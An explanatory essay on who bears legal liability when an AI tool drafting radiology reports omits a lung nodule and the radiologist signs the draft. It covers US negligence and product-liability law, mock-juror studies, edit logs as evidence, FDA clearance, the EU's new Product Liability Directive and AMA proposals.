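Regulators decide whether a company may sell a drafting tool. If the tool makes an error that harms a patient, a court may have to decide who pays. Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. It shows a 14 mm nodule in her right lung, a small round spot that could be an early cancer. The tool omits the nodule from its draft report and describes the lungs as clear, and the radiologist signs the draft unchanged. A year later the nodule has grown, and tests find lung cancer that has spread to her bones.

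A patient harmed by an error in an AI-drafted report might sue the radiologist, the hospital and the maker of the tool. Missed diagnoses are already the usual reason for suing radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025.

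### The radiologist, the hospital and the maker

The claim against the radiologist would be for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, the patient must prove that the radiologist owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The radiologist clearly owed this patient a duty. Whether the radiologist breached it depends on the standard of care, which is what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances.

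Missing a nodule isn't automatically negligent. If a rib partly hid it, other careful radiologists might have missed it too. But jurors see the old X-ray after an expert has pointed to the nodule, and by then it looks obvious. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors that the miss was excusable. Software can miss things that people find easy, so the defence can't show that the nodule was hard to see just by pointing out that the model missed it. A fairer test would be to mix the X-ray with others, show them to radiologists who don't know the outcome, and count how many report the nodule.

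The patient must also show that the delay probably harmed her. She can do this if experts estimate that she had a 70% chance of a cure a year earlier. If her chance was only 40%, the cancer would probably have been incurable anyway, and her claim would fail in many courts. Some American states would still allow her compensation for the lost chance.

A hospital that employs the radiologist is normally also liable for the radiologist's negligence (vicarious liability). The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for example by introducing the tool without testing it on local X-rays, or by leaving radiologists too little time to check drafts.

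She could claim that the maker designed the tool defectively or failed to provide adequate warnings. A single missed nodule wouldn't prove either claim. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that most American states require a plaintiff to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. Her lawyers might argue that the maker should have added a separate nodule detector that triggered a warning whenever it contradicted the draft. They would then need evidence that the detector would have caught this nodule.

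American courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, because it isn't a tangible object. Hogan Lovells' *2023 Life Sciences and Health Care Horizons* (2023) calls whether it counts as one a grey area. If a court decides that it doesn't, the patient has to prove that the maker was careless, which is harder when the company holds the evidence.

### No decided case on an AI draft

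No court appears to have published a decision about an AI-drafted radiology report as of December 2026. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, according to experts, there are few precedents for any kind of AI in radiology. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries from software, including software outside medicine. Plaintiffs often failed because they could show that the software had made an error but not how or why.

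The closest case is probably *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. Joshua Sampson, 29, had heart tests at a clinic after his father died of a congenital heart defect. HeartWise's software turned the measurements into a report that rated his heart ultrasound as normal. Sampson died weeks later of a congenital heart condition.

The result favours makers, but less than short accounts suggest. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The court did reject the negligence claim against HeartWise, but for several reasons. Sampson's widow had never alleged negligent design, and her own experts blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for older people. The court also revived her fraud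 claim against HeartWise because there was evidence that Sampson had relied on its promises about the programme.

The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors went back to the lower court because the defendants had never asked that court to dismiss those claims. The judges therefore didn't decide whether a doctor may rely on software that reports "normal". The woman with the nodule couldn't easily bring a similar fraud claim, since patients rarely choose a hospital for its drafting software.

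### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

With so few real verdicts, researchers have turned to mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. They judged two written cases in which a patient sued a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer that proved fatal. The team randomly assigned them to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. These are the published results for the brain bleed:

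| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had caught the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had caught the cancer.

The woman's case is like the second row, because the draft missed the nodule too. That gives the radiologist little protection, since half the jurors still sided with the patient. The drop from 56% could be chance, because its margin of error is roughly nine points either way with about 260 people per version. Disclosing the error rate made a clearer difference. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is always right, and that learning it isn't makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This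 doesn't fully explain why disclosure also helped when the radiologist and the AI agreed. Perhaps jurors took the error rate as a sign that such misses are common.

Suppose instead that the hospital also ran a nodule detector, and the radiologist dismissed its correct alert. This resembles the last row, where the radiologist did worst. Radiologists may respond by ordering a CT scan whenever software flags something, even when they are confident the software is wrong. Patients would then bear the cost and anxiety of the extra scans.

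### Reading the scan before seeing the AI result

In 2026 Bernstein's team tested whether jurors' verdicts depend on when the radiologist sees the AI result. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants acting as jurors read the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the bleed but the radiologist still concluded that there was none. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

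Jurors were 22 percentage points more likely to side with the patient after the single reading, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 33 points. That is a relative increase of 41%, somewhat less than the "almost 50%" in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading before the AI result from the effect of reading twice. A third version, with two readings after the AI result, would have done so.

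Reading first also guards against automation bias, so it serves patient safety as well as legal caution, though it takes more time. It may not help in the woman's case, because nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the finding too (AJMC, 2026).

### From a vignette to a courtroom

The participants read only a short summary, while jurors in a real trial hear opposing experts, watch the witnesses and argue with each other. Most claims also settle before trial. These percentages therefore don't measure a radiologist's odds of losing a lawsuit. The differences between the groups are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because random assignment makes the groups similar. The results could still influence real cases, since lawyers deciding whether to settle have to guess how a jury would react.

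The results also might not carry over to courts without juries. In Germany, judges rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore presented a case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the case, a cancer patient suffered harm after chemotherapy. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how reasonable her doctor's choice of dose had been.

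Some of the groups judged the same non-standard dose, with only the AI's advice changed. American adults rated it 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor had given it against the AI's advice. German physicians rated it about 6.1 and 5.3, while the German public rated it almost the same in both cases, at 4.80 and 4.73. So medical experts may also penalise a doctor for disagreeing with AI, and the effect isn't just due to laypeople's faith in computers. But this case was about choosing a treatment, where the doctor can weigh the dose the AI recommends, whereas a sentence missing from a draft report gives the radiologist nothing to accept or reject.

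### Drafts and edit logs as evidence

An AI draft becomes the radiologist's report once they sign it, whereas a detector's alert stays separate from the report. By signing, the radiologist adopts every sentence, including ones they would never have written. In the woman's case, the signed report falsely states that her lungs are clear, and the radiologist can't disown that statement by saying that software wrote it.

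The software may also have kept the original draft. In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant records from the other. A log like Northwestern's could show that this radiologist changed nothing and signed after 15 seconds. The patient's lawyers would argue that the radiologist approved the draft without properly checking it. But a short time alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because the average in Hong's drafting study was not much longer, at 19.8 seconds.

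The log would be far more damaging if the draft had mentioned the nodule and the radiologist had deleted the sentence. Radiologists at Northwestern edited drafts heavily, so deletions must be common. Most are probably correct, but the jury would see only the one that was wrong. A note explaining the deletion would help the defence, but writing one for every change would take time.

Logs can also be evidence against the hospital. If they showed that radiologists were accepting more and more drafts unchanged, and the hospital did not investigate, a patient could argue that it knew about the danger.

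A hospital that deletes AI drafts once a radiologist has signed would lose the records it needs for monitoring, along with any proof that its radiologists correct errors. A court could also penalize it for deleting drafts when a lawsuit is likely. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. In the chest X-ray experiment with planted AI errors, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues varied whether the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, but they acknowledge that they couldn't recreate the legal consequences.

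### The maker's defence

The maker will point out that its instructions required a radiologist to check every draft. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* advises companies to present AI as a supplement to independent medical judgement, in both marketing and training. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, there is little precedent for holding the makers of language models liable, partly because of disclaimers.

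This defence is reasonable for an invented fracture. It is weaker for the missing nodule, because omissions are the errors radiologists are least likely to correct. A maker that knows this can't easily claim that the radiologist's failure was unforeseeable. Its position would be worse if it had advertised time savings so large that radiologists would have little time to search the image.

### Would a good score or FDA clearance help?

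A high benchmark score wouldn't show that the radiologist took care with this X-ray, or that the tool was safe for this hospital's patients. The tool's error rate for nodules would be more relevant, but the impression it makes depends on how a lawyer expresses it.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a nodule. The tool reports a nodule in 14 of them, and also in 49 of the 980 patients who have none. It has missed 30% of the nodules, but only six of the 937 drafts that mention no nodule are wrong, or 0.6%. A radiologist could cite the 0.6% to argue that relying on the draft seemed reasonable, while the patient could cite the 30% to argue that it wasn't. When the AI had missed the bleed, Bernstein's team told jurors what share of the AI's negative results were wrong. Telling them what share of bleeds it missed might have a different effect.

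FDA clearance would mainly help the maker, and perhaps only a little. Federal law blocks injury claims in state courts for some devices. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to a device with premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Neither decision settles what happens after De Novo authorisation, the route that the first drafting tool may take. Clearance would show that it was acceptable for the radiologist to use the tool, but it would not show that the radiologist's reading was acceptable.

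Professional guidance could matter more, because courts usually judge a doctor by what other specialists would have done. The American College of Radiology's practice parameters normally include a disclaimer that they are not meant to set a legal standard of care, but an expert witness can still cite them as a sign of good practice. The College's parameter on AI would be most useful against a hospital that had skipped local testing or monitoring, since it is little help in deciding whether a careful radiologist would have seen this nodule.

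The standard of care can also change. If AI drafts prove to help radiologists find more cancers and most hospitals adopt them, a patient could argue that a radiologist was negligent to work without one.

### The EU's new rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, would make the woman's claim against the maker easier. It settles the argument over whether software is a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the maker was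 careless.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No tool finds every nodule, so one missed nodule would not be enough to prove a defect. The claimant would also want the maker's test results for nodules, its records of known failures and its update history. If she presents a plausible case, Article 9 lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.

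Chambers, a legal publisher, lists three situations in which a court must presume that a product is defective unless the maker proves otherwise:

- The maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This would help the woman if the company withheld its nodule results.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Until August 2028 this will mostly mean the Medical Device Regulation, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to medical devices before then.
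- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. A draft about the wrong patient might qualify, but an overlooked nodule probably wouldn't.

Article 10 adds a further presumption for complex technology. If a patient would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its effect, they may need to show only that it is likely. This could matter a great deal when even a model's developers can't explain its errors.

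The Directive also weakens the argument about human review. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to the harm, the maker remains fully liable to the patient, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the other party. The maker could still argue that the required check made the tool safe enough not to be defective.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states must also put the rules into national law by that date. If the woman's hospital had installed its tool in 2025, the 1985 directive would normally apply, even to a draft written in 2027. National law would still govern her claims against the radiologist and the hospital.

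### Do radiologists carry the makers' risk?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. The association argues that a doctor often can't check the information an AI system received. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University write that because people think the doctor controls the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

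The Association's framework assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and health-care organisations, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals use these clauses to make developers pay for errors in a model's output, while hospitals pay for misuse. They think hospitals have the bargaining power to get such terms, but ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors may resist broad promises to pay.

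The argument for leaving liability with radiologists is that they have the image and the training to read it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* distinguishes autonomous tools, whose developers should be liable when the tools are used correctly, from assistive ones, where the clinician can make an independent assessment. A drafting tool is assistive by this definition. Liability also gives radiologists a reason to keep checking drafts carefully. Radiologists are divided on the question. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's error, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

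The argument about unverifiable information is weak for the missed nodule, because the radiologist had the same X-ray as the model. It would be stronger if the draft had wrongly called an old nodule "unchanged" and the earlier X-ray wasn't available, or if the hospital had required all radiologists to use drafts and then raised the number of X-rays each had to read.

The proposed shield might not cover this radiologist. The tool's intended use includes a proper check by a radiologist, so the patient could argue that this one hadn't used it as intended because she signed the report without searching the lungs. If the shield did apply, the patient would be left with a claim against the maker, which American law makes hard to prove. The Association also wants compulsory insurance for AI companies, which would ensure there was money to pay the patient but wouldn't help prove a defect. A shield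 for doctors would be fairer to patients if it came with rules on evidence like those in the European directive.
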